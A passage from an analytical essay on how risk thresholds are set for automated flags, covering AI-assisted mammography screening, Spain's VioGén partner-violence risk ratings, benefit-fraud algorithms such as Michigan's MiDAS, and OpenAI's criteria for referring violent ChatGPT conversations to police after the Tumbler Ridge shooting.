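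A more convincing difference is what happens after a false flag. In MASAI, a false flag led to one more reading by a second radiologist, and the woman heard nothing unless the readers decided to recall her. The extra readings for 3,800 high scores were a small addition to a workload that had fallen by more than 48,000 readings. A false sepsis alert interrupts someone's other work, and another may follow an hour later for the same patient. Under the cost rule for setting thresholds, a low PPV would be much more acceptable in MASAI than for sepsis alerts.

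Misses were also less dangerous in MASAI because a low score removed only the second reader, so the software could not close a case by itself. An earlier study of about 9,600 mammograms, *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*, estimated the effect of letting software close cases alone. If no human had read the mammograms scored 1 to 5, about half of all mammograms would have needed no radiologist and 28% of the false positives would have disappeared, but 7 of 68 cancers would have been missed. A panel of radiologists considered six of those seven clearly visible. Closing only scores of 1 and 2 would have missed no cancers, but a sample of 68 cancers could easily show no misses even if the true miss rate were 4%.

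The tasks also differ in timing. A mammogram gets one score and one decision, and the evidence doesn't change while the radiologist looks at it. A patient's risk of sepsis changes by the hour, so the system has to decide when to alert as well as whom to alert about. Most of the problems with time windows and muting come from deciding when to alert.

These differences could explain why the score did little harm and saved so much work, but they don't explain the additional cancers detected. Under the routing rule, more than 90% of mammograms had one radiologist instead of two, and the rest had the usual two. No mammogram got more readers than it would have in the other group, where all were double-read, so the extra detection must have come from how the radiologists read. There are several possible reasons they read differently.

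The marks may have pointed radiologists to things they would have overlooked. The scores may have made them more alert when cancer was likely and more relaxed when it wasn't, an effect that Hernström and colleagues intended and call a "beneficial bias". Radiologists may also have caught some cancers because they were told to recall women with extra-high scores, and they may have been less tired because they had fewer images to read. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that detection in the first 80,033 women was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. The advantage had grown by the end of the trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had learned to use the software and come to trust it more.

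MASAI tested all of this together, so its results can't show which part caused the effect. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which one radiologist reads each mammogram, software support raised detection by 13.8%, which suggests that better information can help without any routing. In ScreenTrustCAD, replacing one of two radiologists with software changed detection very little. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which reviews all three trials, calculates a pooled result but advises against using it because the trials addressed different questions. To isolate the effect of routing, a trial would have to give every radiologist the same scores and marks, then use the scores to choose mammograms for double reading in one group and choose them at random in another.

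The result may also depend on local conditions. MASAI used one brand of software and one make of X-ray machine in a country where recall rates were already low, and its radiologists knew which group each scan belonged to. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that Danish and German programmes also found more cancers with AI and had no rise in recalls, but those studies were not randomised.

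The meaning of a score of 10 also varies between studies and software versions. The version used in MASAI gave a 10 to 93% of screen-detected cancers in the Norwegian county study but to 87% in the comparison of software versions. The later version in that comparison gave a 10 to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, but to no more of the interval cancers than the earlier version did. A programme that installs an update can therefore change which women get a second reader without changing its threshold.

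## What happens when a risk label decides whom the state protects or investigates?

In the Swedish mammography trial, one radiologist still read the mammogram of a woman with a low score. In policing, a woman who has reported a violent partner can receive little more than follow-up calls if her case is labelled low risk. Honest benefit claimants can become suspects when a fraud detection system labels them high risk. In both policing and fraud detection, the people harmed have no say in where the threshold is set.

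### How VioGén turns answers into protection

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to rate the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. It started in July 2007 and covers the whole country except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own systems. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the protocol now in force, reports more than 7.1 million assessments since the system started.

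An officer interviews the woman, consults other sources and marks 35 risk factors on a form as present or absent. Examples are the use of a weapon, jealousy, threats of suicide by the man, and the woman's wish to end the relationship. The software then adds up a weight for each factor that is present:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₅x₃₅

Here x is 1 if a factor is present and 0 if it is absent. Each weight w is an odds ratio, the odds of repeat violence in past cases with the factor divided by the odds in cases without it. Quijano-Sánchez, Liberatore and colleagues (2021), in *A Twist in Intimate Partner Violence Risk Assessment Tools*, explain that the weights are based on 6,613 cases in 2015 and on whether violence recurred within six months. VioGén's designers used rules of thumb and their own expertise, rather than data, to set the thresholds that divide the score into levels.

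Until 2025 there were five levels: negligible (officially "unappreciated"), low, medium, high and extreme. The officer can change the level, and the final level determines the woman's protection. At the extreme level, police guard her around the clock. At the high level, they patrol near her home and watch the man's movements. Women at the lowest levels mainly get follow-up calls. The level also sets the date of the next review, when an officer fills in a second form and the software calculates a new score.

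The date of the follow-up can matter as much as the protection. In January 2025, a woman named Lina reported her former partner in Benalmádena, and VioGén rated her risk as medium. According to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, a medium rating called for a follow-up within 30 days, and a high rating for one within a week. Lina died in a fire at her home three weeks after her report, and police arrested the former partner.

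### What the figures for low ratings show

A 2024 New York Times investigation gives the fullest public figures on Spain's VioGén system. Spain then had 92,000 active cases, 83% of them rated negligible or low risk. About 8% of the women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those at low risk had reported further harm. In judicial reports published between 2010 and 2022, the reporters also found the ratings of 98 women who were later killed by partners or former partners. VioGén had rated 55 of them, or 56%, at negligible or low risk.

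The two lowest levels therefore held 83% of the cases and 56% of the killings, while the upper three held 17% of the cases and 44% of the killings. The risk per case in the lower group, relative to the upper group, was

(56 ÷ 83) ÷ (44 ÷ 17) ≈ 0.26

or about a quarter. So the label carries real information about who is in danger, but a threshold between low and medium still misses more than half of the women who are killed.

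The ratio is rough. With only 98 deaths, chance alone could put it anywhere from about a sixth to two fifths. The killings also go back more than a decade, while the caseload is a snapshot from 2024. Many active cases have been reviewed several times. If risk levels tend to fall over time, the snapshot will contain a larger share of low ratings than police give at a first report, and the label will be less informative than the calculation suggests.

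For repeat violence of any kind, the levels differ more. *Intimate Partner Homicide Risk Assessment by Police in Spain* (López-Ossorio, González-Álvarez and colleagues, 2021) gives rates of 8.3% to 13.7% for the lowest levels and 54.1% for the two highest. But only about 1% of active cases are at the highest levels. Out of 100,000 women, roughly 7,000 to 11,000 of the 83,000 at the lowest levels would be harmed again, compared with about 540 of the 1,000 at the highest. Most repeat harm happens to women with a low label because far more women have one.

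### A score for the wrong outcome

VioGén's original score predicts another assault rather than a homicide. López-Ossorio and colleagues, several of whom worked for the interior ministry, tested whether it could predict both. They compared 159 homicides with 2,000 reports of non-fatal violence. The original score distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.54, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

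Thirteen of the 35 factors did predict homicide, though often with different weights. Suicide threats by the man had the largest odds ratio, 8.1, followed by his money or work problems at 6.3. The researchers used these thirteen to build a second score, the H-Scale, which adds the odds ratios of the factors present. A total of up to 3.2 is low, up to 12.9 is medium, and anything above that is high. A man's suicide threats alone would make a case medium on this scale, and adding money problems would make it high (8.1 + 6.3 = 14.4).

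In the validation sample the H-Scale had an AUROC of 0.80.

| H-Scale level | Share of sample | Share of homicides |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 56.0% | 15.9% |
| Medium | 31.3% | 36.5% |
| High | 12.7% | 47.6% |

Since 2019 the software has calculated both scores from the same form. The second score can raise the level that the first produces, and can also mark a case as of "special relevance", which alerts judges and prosecutors. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) reports that the number of high-risk cases almost doubled after the change.

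Of the five faults, this revision corrected the wrong target, which no new threshold could have done. However, the evidence for it is weakened by how the data were collected. Only 27.6% of the women killed had ever reported the man. For the rest, professionals filled in the form after the death, using information from reviews of the killings. One factor on the form, the woman's own belief that the man could kill her, was far rarer among the homicides (odds ratio 0.13), probably because many of these women were never asked. This may also explain why the old score looks worthless here yet seems informative in the ratings of the 98 women, which were made before their deaths. Neither 0.54 nor 0.80 is a reliable estimate for women who go to the police.

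The reported PPV of 19% also depends on the sample, in which one case in ten was a homicide. The interior ministry counts 247 killings among about 814,000 women assessed since 2007, a base rate of 0.03%. With the same sensitivity (84%) and specificity (60%), about one in 1,600 cases at medium or above on the H-Scale would end in a killing. At the high level, it would be about one in 600. Such odds can justify asking a forensic expert for a second opinion, but no police force could guard 600 women around the clock to prevent one killing.

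### Which cases were under-protected?

Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues studied follow-up reviews instead of first reports, using 252,689 forms from 44,655 cases. They defined the right risk level for each case in hindsight. If the woman suffered no further harm before her next review, the right level was the one the officer had assigned. If she did, it was the lowest level whose review would have come before the harm. Under this rule, a woman rated low who was attacked after ten days should have been rated high, because a high rating requires a review within seven days.

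By this standard, VioGén's recommendation was too low in 15.5% of forms. A machine-learning model reduced that to 11.5%, with slightly better overall accuracy (81.2% against 80.6%). Most of the gain came from the history of the case, such as earlier risk levels and answers that had changed since the last review. Without that history, the share rated too low rose to about 14.5%. Leaving out ages, places and police institutions instead raised it only to 11.7%.

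The paper equates the difference with 10,222 cases of repeat harm that better ratings could have prevented. This claim is too strong. The method also counts VioGén's recommendation as too low whenever an officer raised it and nothing happened afterwards, and such forms make up about half of the 15.5%. An earlier review would not necessarily stop an attack either. The method can never show that a woman had more protection than she needed, because it always treats an uneventful period as confirming the officer's level.

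The paper's data on repeat harm before the next review show how hard these levels are to judge.

| Level assigned by the officer | Next review due | Repeat harm before it |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme | 72 hours | 13.2% |
| High | 7 days | 8.3% |
| Medium | 30 days | 8.1% |
| Low | 60 days | 5.0% |
| Negligible | 60 days, only with a protection order | 9.6% |

Similar shares of women at the medium and high levels were harmed, but the harm at the high level happened in about a quarter of the time. The 9.6% at the negligible level may partly reflect a serious failure of ranking, but women at that level had no scheduled review unless a court order was in force, so a new form often existed only because something had happened. Women who had been harmed since their previous review were about twice as likely to be harmed again as the others (15.3% against 7.1%). For those whom officers nevertheless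 left at the negligible level, a group small enough to re-examine case by case, the figure was 27.8%.

### How often do officers change the level?

Officials told the New York Times that police accept VioGén's rating about 95% of the time. AlgorithmWatch and the BBC trace the figure to a 2014 study, so it describes a much earlier version of the system. In the follow-up forms from 2016 onwards, officers kept the recommended level in 86.7% of cases, raised it in 8.9% and lowered it in 4.4%. They disagreed most with extreme ratings, keeping only 62% of them.

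Officers' high rate of agreement with the software doesn't prove that they defer to it, because they would also agree if it were usually right. The harm is easier to see in individual cases, where one authority can rely on a wrong label from another. In 2016 VioGén rated Stefany González Escarraman's risk as negligible after her husband had punched and choked her. A judge refused her a restraining order, citing the rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. A court ruled in 2020 that the state had failed to assess her risk adequately.

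In other cases the label was wrong because police had not collected the information the form needed, and changing a threshold or weight could not have corrected that. Lobna Hemid went to the police near Madrid in January 2022, after her husband had beaten her with a piece of a shoe rack. A police report describes her as tired and wanting to end the interview and go home. Neighbours who had heard her screams told the New York Times that nobody interviewed them. VioGén rated her risk as low, and her husband killed her seven weeks later.

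### An audit from outside, and the ministry's replies

Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, offered in 2018 to examine VioGén confidentially and for free. The ministry did not take up the offer, so Eticas reconstructed what it could from interviews with women and public records. *The External Audit of the VioGen System* reports that 45% of cases were rated "unappreciated" and that only one in seven women who sought police protection in 2021 received it. Eticas counted 71 women killed between 2003 and 2021 who had reported the man without getting a risk level that brings police protection. More than 80% of the women interviewed described problems with the questionnaire, often because they had answered it while in shock.

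Some of the audit's claims are well supported. In the data of Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues, 43% of follow-up forms carried the lowest risk level, close to the 45% in the audit. Other claims are doubtful. The audit's figure of 3% for women rated medium or higher is hard to reconcile with its own figure of one in seven or with the ministry's 17%. Eticas also claims that the system gives out only as many extreme ratings as the budget allows. According to the current protocol, the cut-off points do not change as the system runs. This answers the claim for the new version, but outsiders cannot check whether the claim was true of the version Eticas studied.

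Juan José López-Ossorio, who heads research on gender violence at the ministry and helped create VioGén, dismissed the audit in an interview with the BBC: "If you don't have access to the data, how can you interpret it?" His objection is fair when applied to the numbers, but the ministry controls access to the data. He also fears that an external audit could endanger the women whose cases are on file. Having an auditor work inside the ministry on anonymised records would address much of that concern, and the ministry has already given such records to academic researchers.

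In its broader defence, the ministry argues that the ratings of women who were killed are misleading, because some died more than a year after their first assessment and others at the hands of a different partner. This weakens the figure of 55 out of 98, but the figure can't be dismissed without the ratings of all 247 women, which the ministry has declined to release. The ministry also points out that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. Police protection probably contributed, but the fall doesn't show how much the score itself added. VioGén was introduced alongside specialised courts and new protection measures, and the comparison includes no similar women whom police protected without a score.

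### What VioGén 2 changed

Spain introduced a new version of the software, VioGén 2, in October 2024. The accompanying protocol took effect in the summer of 2025, and Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática (2025) describes police training for the change. The protocol's most visible reform is abolishing the negligible risk level. According to the protocol, the name seemed to deny any risk, yet some women assigned that level later suffered serious attacks. There are now four levels, and the low one has two subgroups, depending on whether court measures are in force. Officers must complete the assessment before the woman leaves the station, and they still make the final decision. The system does not use machine learning.

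Renaming a risk level doesn't move anyone across a threshold. Ministerio del Interior's *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025) gives the distribution at the end of October 2025.

| Level | Active cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 89,006 | 85.0% |
| Medium | 14,753 | 14.1% |
| High | 988 | 0.9% |
| Extreme | 23 | 0.02% |

The lowest level now holds 85% of cases, about as many as the two lowest held together in 2024. The distribution had hardly changed by the end of July 2026, when 1,165 of 104,666 cases were rated high and 14 extreme, according to El Periódico Extremadura's *Más de 500 casos de violencia de género están en riesgo medio* (2026). These counts show how police distribute protection but do not show whether the ratings have become more accurate.

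In the same figures, 13,464 cases are marked as being of special relevance, which warns of very serious or lethal violence. Only cases rated medium risk or above can carry this mark. If there were about as many medium cases as in October, roughly five in six eligible cases carried it, so it does little to separate the most dangerous cases from the rest. The mark also triggers a recommendation that judges and prosecutors order a further forensic assessment. Bolaños (2026), in *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas*, reports that the units that assess victims are overloaded or do not yet exist. The state's coordinating prosecutor for violence against women nevertheless considers VioGén 2 a good tool.

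Recent deaths have renewed the criticism, though they are weak evidence about the score. The regional government, Comunidad de Madrid, has asked for a review of the questionnaires because three of the last four women killed in the region since October 2025 had a low rating. Since 85% of all cases have that rating, the expected number of low ratings among four deaths is between three and four if the label is completely uninformative, and between two and three if it is as informative as the earlier ratio suggests. Four deaths are too few to distinguish these possibilities. A woman killed in Bilbao in November 2026 also had the lowest rating, but Orain's *La mujer asesinada en Bilbao fue calificada por la Ertzaintza de riesgo* (2026) makes clear that it came from the Basque police, not from VioGén.

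Many protection failures happen after the risk rating or without one. Elia (2026), in *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección*, counts eight victims who had restraining orders when they died. A Civil Guard officer whose former partner killed her in August 2026 had asked a court for new protection the previous December. The court found that she had not objectively justified her fear, according to infoLibre's *Cuando el sistema desoye a las víctimas*. A tracking bracelet had once protected her, but that measure had lapsed. In La Voz de Galicia's *La fiscala de Violencia sobre la Mujer rechaza que existan fallos* (2026), the prosecutor for violence against women denies that VioGén is failing but suggests asking police for a fresh risk assessment before any protection order ends. No protocol requires one. Such a rule would fix the escalation process without changing how risk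 is scored.

Three quarters of the women killed since 2007 had no VioGén rating because nobody had reported their cases to the police, so a better threshold would not have helped them.

### When a flag starts a fraud investigation

Authorities in several countries also use algorithms to look for benefit fraud. A flag in these systems brings suspicion instead of help, so the greater danger is over-escalation.

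In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a system that compared what claimants had declared with employers' records. A mismatch triggered a fraud case. The software caused some mismatches itself, because it could spread a worker's earnings evenly over a three-month period, so that someone who had lost a job halfway through appeared to have earned wages while claiming benefits. The system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used, and could treat a failure to reply as proof of fraud. The claimant then had to repay the benefits, plus a penalty of four times that amount and interest. The state collected the debt from wages and tax refunds.

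The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from the first two years. Of the 40,195 that the software made alone, 85% were wrong, compared with 44% of the 22,589 in which a person took some part. The error rate was much lower with human involvement, although the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. Michigan stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in 2015. In 2022, its supreme court allowed claimants to seek damages, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

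A mismatch between two records is a reasonable basis for asking a question. The most damaging fault of MiDAS was that it imposed a penalty instead. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of people wrongly accused, but MiDAS would still have punished everyone it flagged without a hearing.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used risk scores for a milder action, choosing which housing benefit claims to review. The benefit helps people on low incomes pay rent, and local councils reviewed the claims with the highest risk of fraud or error. Figures that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained and the Guardian published in June 2024 show that about two thirds of the claims flagged over three years were correct, so some 200,000 households went through an unnecessary review. Councils were still carrying out these reviews when the figures appeared.

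A PPV of about one third is higher than the sepsis alerts achieved at any of the four American health systems, and far higher than the 15% for MiDAS when it operated alone. Claimants under review have to provide evidence of their income and circumstances again, which is stressful and takes time, but a council officer looks at the evidence before anyone loses money.

Amsterdam tried to make its welfare screening model, Smart Check, fairer before using it. The model scored new applications on 15 characteristics, excluding nationality and gender, and sent those above a threshold to an investigator. An early version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others, so the city reweighted the training data and then piloted the model on real applications in 2023. A joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, published in 2025,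 found that the pilot wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. The model also flagged more people than expected and was little better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The city abandoned it after the pilot, which had shown on a small scale that correcting a disparity in old data did not guarantee equal treatment of new applicants.

### Who bears the cost of each error?

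A VioGén rating that is too low leaves a woman and her children with too little protection, while one that is too high takes up police hours that another woman may need more. One commander in Seville told the New York Times that about 20 new cases arrive every day, and a police union reported that some officers were responsible for more than 100 victims each. In October 2025, moving every low-risk case up to medium would have raised the number of women with at least medium-level protection from 15,764 to 104,770. Without more officers, the protection each woman received would soon be much weaker.

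In fraud detection, each error falls on the opposite party. A missed case loses public money, and a claimant who is wrongly flagged loses time, income or reputation. In both settings, the authority that sets the threshold pays for one error from its own budget, while someone else bears the other. This creates an incentive to set thresholds too high for protection and too low for investigation, though it doesn't prove that any of these agencies acted on it.

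In the cost formula, the threshold for review depends heavily on whose costs the agency counts. Suppose a review takes 50 of staff time and finding a wrong claim saves 1,000. An agency that counts only its own costs should review any claim with a risk above 5%. If a needless review also costs an honest claimant the equivalent of 100, the threshold rises to about 14%, and flags that are right a third of the time, like the British ones, may still be worth having. If a false flag leads straight to 5,000 in repayments and penalties, the threshold rises to 84%, far above the 15% of cases in which MiDAS was right when it acted alone.

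## When should a flagged chatbot conversation be reported to the police?

Spanish police decide how much protection a woman's answers justify, but when someone describes a violent plan to a chatbot, the company that runs it decides whether the police find out. In June 2025, OpenAI decided not to contact the police about the ChatGPT account of a Canadian teenager, who killed eight people eight months later.

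### From automated flag to police referral

OpenAI's policy *Our commitment to community safety*, published on 28 April 2026, describes how a conversation can reach the police.

| Stage | Who or what decides | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other software | The case goes to a person |
| Human review | Trained staff, who read the surrounding conversation and look for patterns over time | Dismissal, a ban or closer investigation |
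| Account ban | OpenAI, once it finds a serious enough breach of its rules | The user loses access and can appeal |
| In-depth investigation | Staff using structured criteria, with mental-health and behavioural experts for difficult cases | Referral to the police, or no referral |

The first threshold in the review process applies to the output of software, but the last, for notifying the police, is a standard written in words. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others. The threshold for banning a user is lower, and OpenAI does not report most bans for violence to the police.

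### What happened before and after Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of a teenager who later carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Human reviewers considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. She had described gun violence over several days, and some employees wanted to alert the authorities, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it to the police. The company later told CityNews that the activity had not met its threshold for reporting (*Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*, 2026).

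On 10 February 2026, she killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after learning of the attack.

Sixteen days after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the reviewers had found no "credible and imminent planning" in what they could see at the time. O'Leary added that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without ever discussing the target, means and timing of an attack, and that it would have referred the account under the new criteria. OpenAI also disclosed in the letter that the shooter had used a second ChatGPT account, which it discovered only after her name became public.

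In this case, the detector flagged the conversation and human reviewers saw it, but it didn't meet the last threshold, the one for reporting to the police. A more sensitive or better-calibrated detector would have made no difference.

The word "imminent" may have caused a deeper problem than a wrong cut, which is the fault in the scheme of five that this case first resembles. The attack came eight months after the ban. If she had no definite plan in June, a reviewer could correctly conclude that no attack was imminent and still leave a dangerous person unreported. The reviewer would then have been judging the wrong outcome, whether she would attack soon instead of whether she would attack at all. Sepsis alerts had a similar problem with time windows.

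The ban was also a weak response. She kept using the product through another account, and Harrison Dupré writes in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post* that OpenAI's customer service has encouraged banned users to open new accounts. Even if the ban had worked, nobody outside the company would have learned from it that she might be dangerous.

O'Leary dates the work on the criteria to "several months" before the letter, so it probably began before the attack. New criteria don't help with a case closed under the old ones unless someone reopens it. In March, Solomon asked OpenAI to revisit every message flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

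OpenAI's April policy still requires an imminent and credible risk, but the company has changed what evidence it accepts as meeting that test. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the wording how far the threshold has moved. In February, Solomon told BetaKit that Canadians should know how the company applies its escalation thresholds (*Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*).

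### Why the first flag can't go straight to the police

Planned killings are so rare that even an excellent detector would produce mostly false flags. Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users and one in a million, or 1,200 people, is planning violence. Suppose also that the detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It would flag 1,080 of the people planning violence and about 1.2 million harmless users, so only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct.

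Human review changes these proportions. Suppose reviewers, and then investigators, each keep 90% of the real cases they see and 1% of the harmless ones.

| After this stage (assumed numbers) | Real cases left | Harmless cases left | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | 1,080 | 1,200,000 | 0.09% |
| Human review | 972 | 12,000 | 7.5% |
| In-depth investigation | 875 | 120 | 88% |

Reading the first batch at five minutes per case would take about 100,000 hours, or a year's work for 55 people. A large company could afford that. The result depends much more on how accurately those people judge the cases. If both stages let through 10% of the harmless cases instead of 1%, the police would receive 12,000 wrong referrals alongside the 875 right ones. The table also leaves out shared errors, but convincing crime fiction that fools the software may fool the reviewer too.

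The base-rate problem is therefore a strong argument against sending automated flags directly to the police, but a much weaker one against lowering the final threshold for reporting. Human reviewers have already removed most of the harmless cases by that stage, which the Tumbler Ridge account had reached.

Many American school districts use software that scans what pupils write on school accounts and alerts staff to possible violence, self-harm or bullying. In 2025, the Associated Press analysed records from the school district of Lawrence, Kansas, which used one such product, Gaggle. The district received more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and school officials judged almost two thirds of them to be non-issues. Over 200 of these false alarms came from homework.

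A PPV of about one third is far higher than the 0.09% in the example. Gaggle's staff screen flags before they reach the school, and the software looks for problems that are much more common among teenagers than planned killings. The officials' judgments may be wrong in both directions, and one district can't represent all districts. This PPV may be good enough for an alert that leads a counsellor to talk privately with a pupil.

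The threshold would be much too low if every alert brought the police. The same investigation describes a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee who made an offensive joke about killing people in an online chat with classmates. Gaggle's software flagged it, and police arrested her the same morning. Her mother said that officers strip-searched the girl and that she spent the night in a cell. Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence immediately, which leaves staff little discretion when a student is joking. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the product as intended, because it is meant to let adults step in before a problem becomes a police matter.

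### What do 200 referrals show?

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of the year. It gave no earlier figure, but The Wall Street Journal's sources said that in mid-2025 it usually referred about 15 to 30 cases a year. At the new pace, OpenAI would make more than 800 referrals a year, at least 25 times as many. User growth can hardly explain such a rise, so the company has probably lowered its threshold considerably, although better detection may have contributed.

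Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the announcement omitted the countries and agencies involved, the number of cases with a specific target, the number of arrests or charges, and the number of users and conversations the figure covers. Without data on outcomes, nobody outside the company can calculate what share of the referrals were false.

The miss rate is even harder to work out because it depends on how many people were planning violence during the quarter, which can't be worked out from the number of referrals. Even if all 200 referrals were correct, OpenAI would have reported only one in six of these people if there were 1,200 of them, but most of them if there were 250.

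OpenAI does publish regular counts of its reports of child abuse material. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house in the first half of 2026. These reports depend less on predicting what someone will do, because the material itself is usually the offence. American law also requires companies to report any they find. Mistakes still happen. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, recalls that automatic reporting has caught parents who photographed their child in the bath.

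The company has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, with an update every six months. It has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of bans.

### A referral that is hard to count

OpenAI claims that its referrals are disrupting violent plots. One of the two news reports it cites as evidence concerns a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo, Brazil. For about two months he had written to ChatGPT about killing people. In one message, he claimed to have offered someone 50,000 reais to kill him and his eight-year-old son. He had also looked up the effects of toxic substances.

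OpenAI told the FBI about a father's ChatGPT conversations, and the FBI informed the Brazilian authorities. The case reached the state police on 16 June 2026. They arrested him three days later, one day before they believed he would act. Gazeta News' *Alerta enviado após conversas no ChatGPT ajuda a impedir plano de pai* (2026) reports that Brazil's justice ministry knew of only two earlier cases of this kind.

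The farmer spent 54 days in custody. A court released him on 13 August because the police had still not finished their investigation and prosecutors had filed no charge. He had to wear an electronic tag and stay away from his son and the boy's mother. Correio Braziliense's *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (2026) reports that police found four bottles of an unknown substance and a tied rope at his home, which they took as a sign that he intended to kill himself. The officer in charge considered the information from OpenAI corroborated. The farmer admitted some of the searches but denied that he meant to kill the boy.

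Rijo reports that the man's lawyer also disputes the evidence, arguing that OpenAI gave investigators only what his client had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies matter because a violent sentence can mean different things depending on whether the chatbot had proposed a story, asked a leading question or urged the person to get help. OpenAI's reviewers are supposed to read a flagged message in context, and the police and the defence need the same context to judge it.

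The case can't yet be counted as either a true or a false referral. The court released him because of delay, not because it found him innocent, and an arrest doesn't prove there was a plot. If OpenAI counts arrests as successes, its figures will make the threshold look more accurate than it is.

### Should the threshold be lower?

People who want more referrals point out that a needless police visit is frightening, but a missed attack can kill a classroom of children. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI staff from several departments met to settle the criteria for reporting and went through about ten cases. The company's investigators argued for reporting far more often. One case concerned a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting, and the company had reported that student. Another concerned a teenager in Texas who had role-played shooting his teachers and classmates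 in sessions lasting hours, and had uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself with a gun. OpenAI's leaders decided not to report him.

As far as the employees know, the Texan has not hurt anyone, but that doesn't show that the decision was right. If he had a 5% chance of attacking his school, the odds were 19 to 1 that he wouldn't, and many people would still want someone to check on a boy with a gun and that level of risk.

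OpenAI's lawyers argued for giving users more privacy, a view its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly shared. The company has warned that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family. People use chatbots to write fiction, ask about the news and talk about anger they will never act on, and some would stop if they thought the police might read their conversations. This could be a loss if the chatbot would have steered them towards help, though nobody seems to have measured how often that happens.

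Leyton-Brown expects stricter reporting to lead to more wrongful flags, but he does not conclude that companies should leave conversations unmonitored. He thinks society should regulate the threshold for reporting instead of leaving it to private companies.

Weighing wrongful police visits against prevented attacks makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose people would accept 99 wrongful visits to prevent one deadly attack. If the police could stop every attack they heard about, OpenAI should refer anyone whose risk is above 1%. If they could stop only half, the threshold would be about 2%. Both thresholds are far below what most people would call a credible and imminent risk.

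If a referral is likely to lead to weeks in jail rather than a visit, people might accept only nine wrongful referrals for each attack prevented. If the police again stop half of the attacks, the threshold would rise to about 18%. OpenAI can't know in advance what a referral will lead to, because the same referral may lead to a visit from a social worker in one country and prison in another.

The share of attacks that the police could stop is also unknown. The Tumbler Ridge shooter had already been in contact with police over her mental health, according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. A report from OpenAI might have given officers the information they needed to intervene, or they might have filed it without acting on it.

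On balance, the arguments favor a lower threshold for police referral after human review than the one OpenAI set in 2025. Some 15 to 30 referrals a year from hundreds of millions of users suggest a very strict test, and OpenAI has concluded that the test was wrong for the account that mattered most. OpenAI has not published the outcomes needed to judge whether more than 800 referrals a year is too many, too few or about right.

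### What the courts may decide

Relatives and survivors filed seven lawsuits in April 2026 and thirty more on 2 September. They claim that the software flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that a safety team recommended telling the police, and that OpenAI's leaders overruled the team. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, says it is completely untrue that the people making these decisions do not prioritise safety. He also denies that Chris Lehane, the executive the plaintiffs name as the decision-maker, took part in the original decision.

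On 21 September, the province of British Columbia and the local school board also sued OpenAI, in a federal court in California. They want the company to pay for emergency services, health care and a new school. In *B.C. sues OpenAI*, an analysis of the 39-page complaint, Sharma (2026) counts eight claims and stresses that no court has tested any of them.

The central claim draws on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 ruling by California's supreme court about a psychotherapist whose patient had spoken of killing a woman and later killed her. The court held that a therapist in this position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. It is an open question whether the duty extends to a chatbot company. A therapist knows the patient and forms a judgment during the conversation, whereas OpenAI's staff see a conversation only if software has flagged it. But by the time the company banned this account,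 its staff had read the messages and discussed whether to contact the police, so the comparison is closer than it would be for an unread chat.

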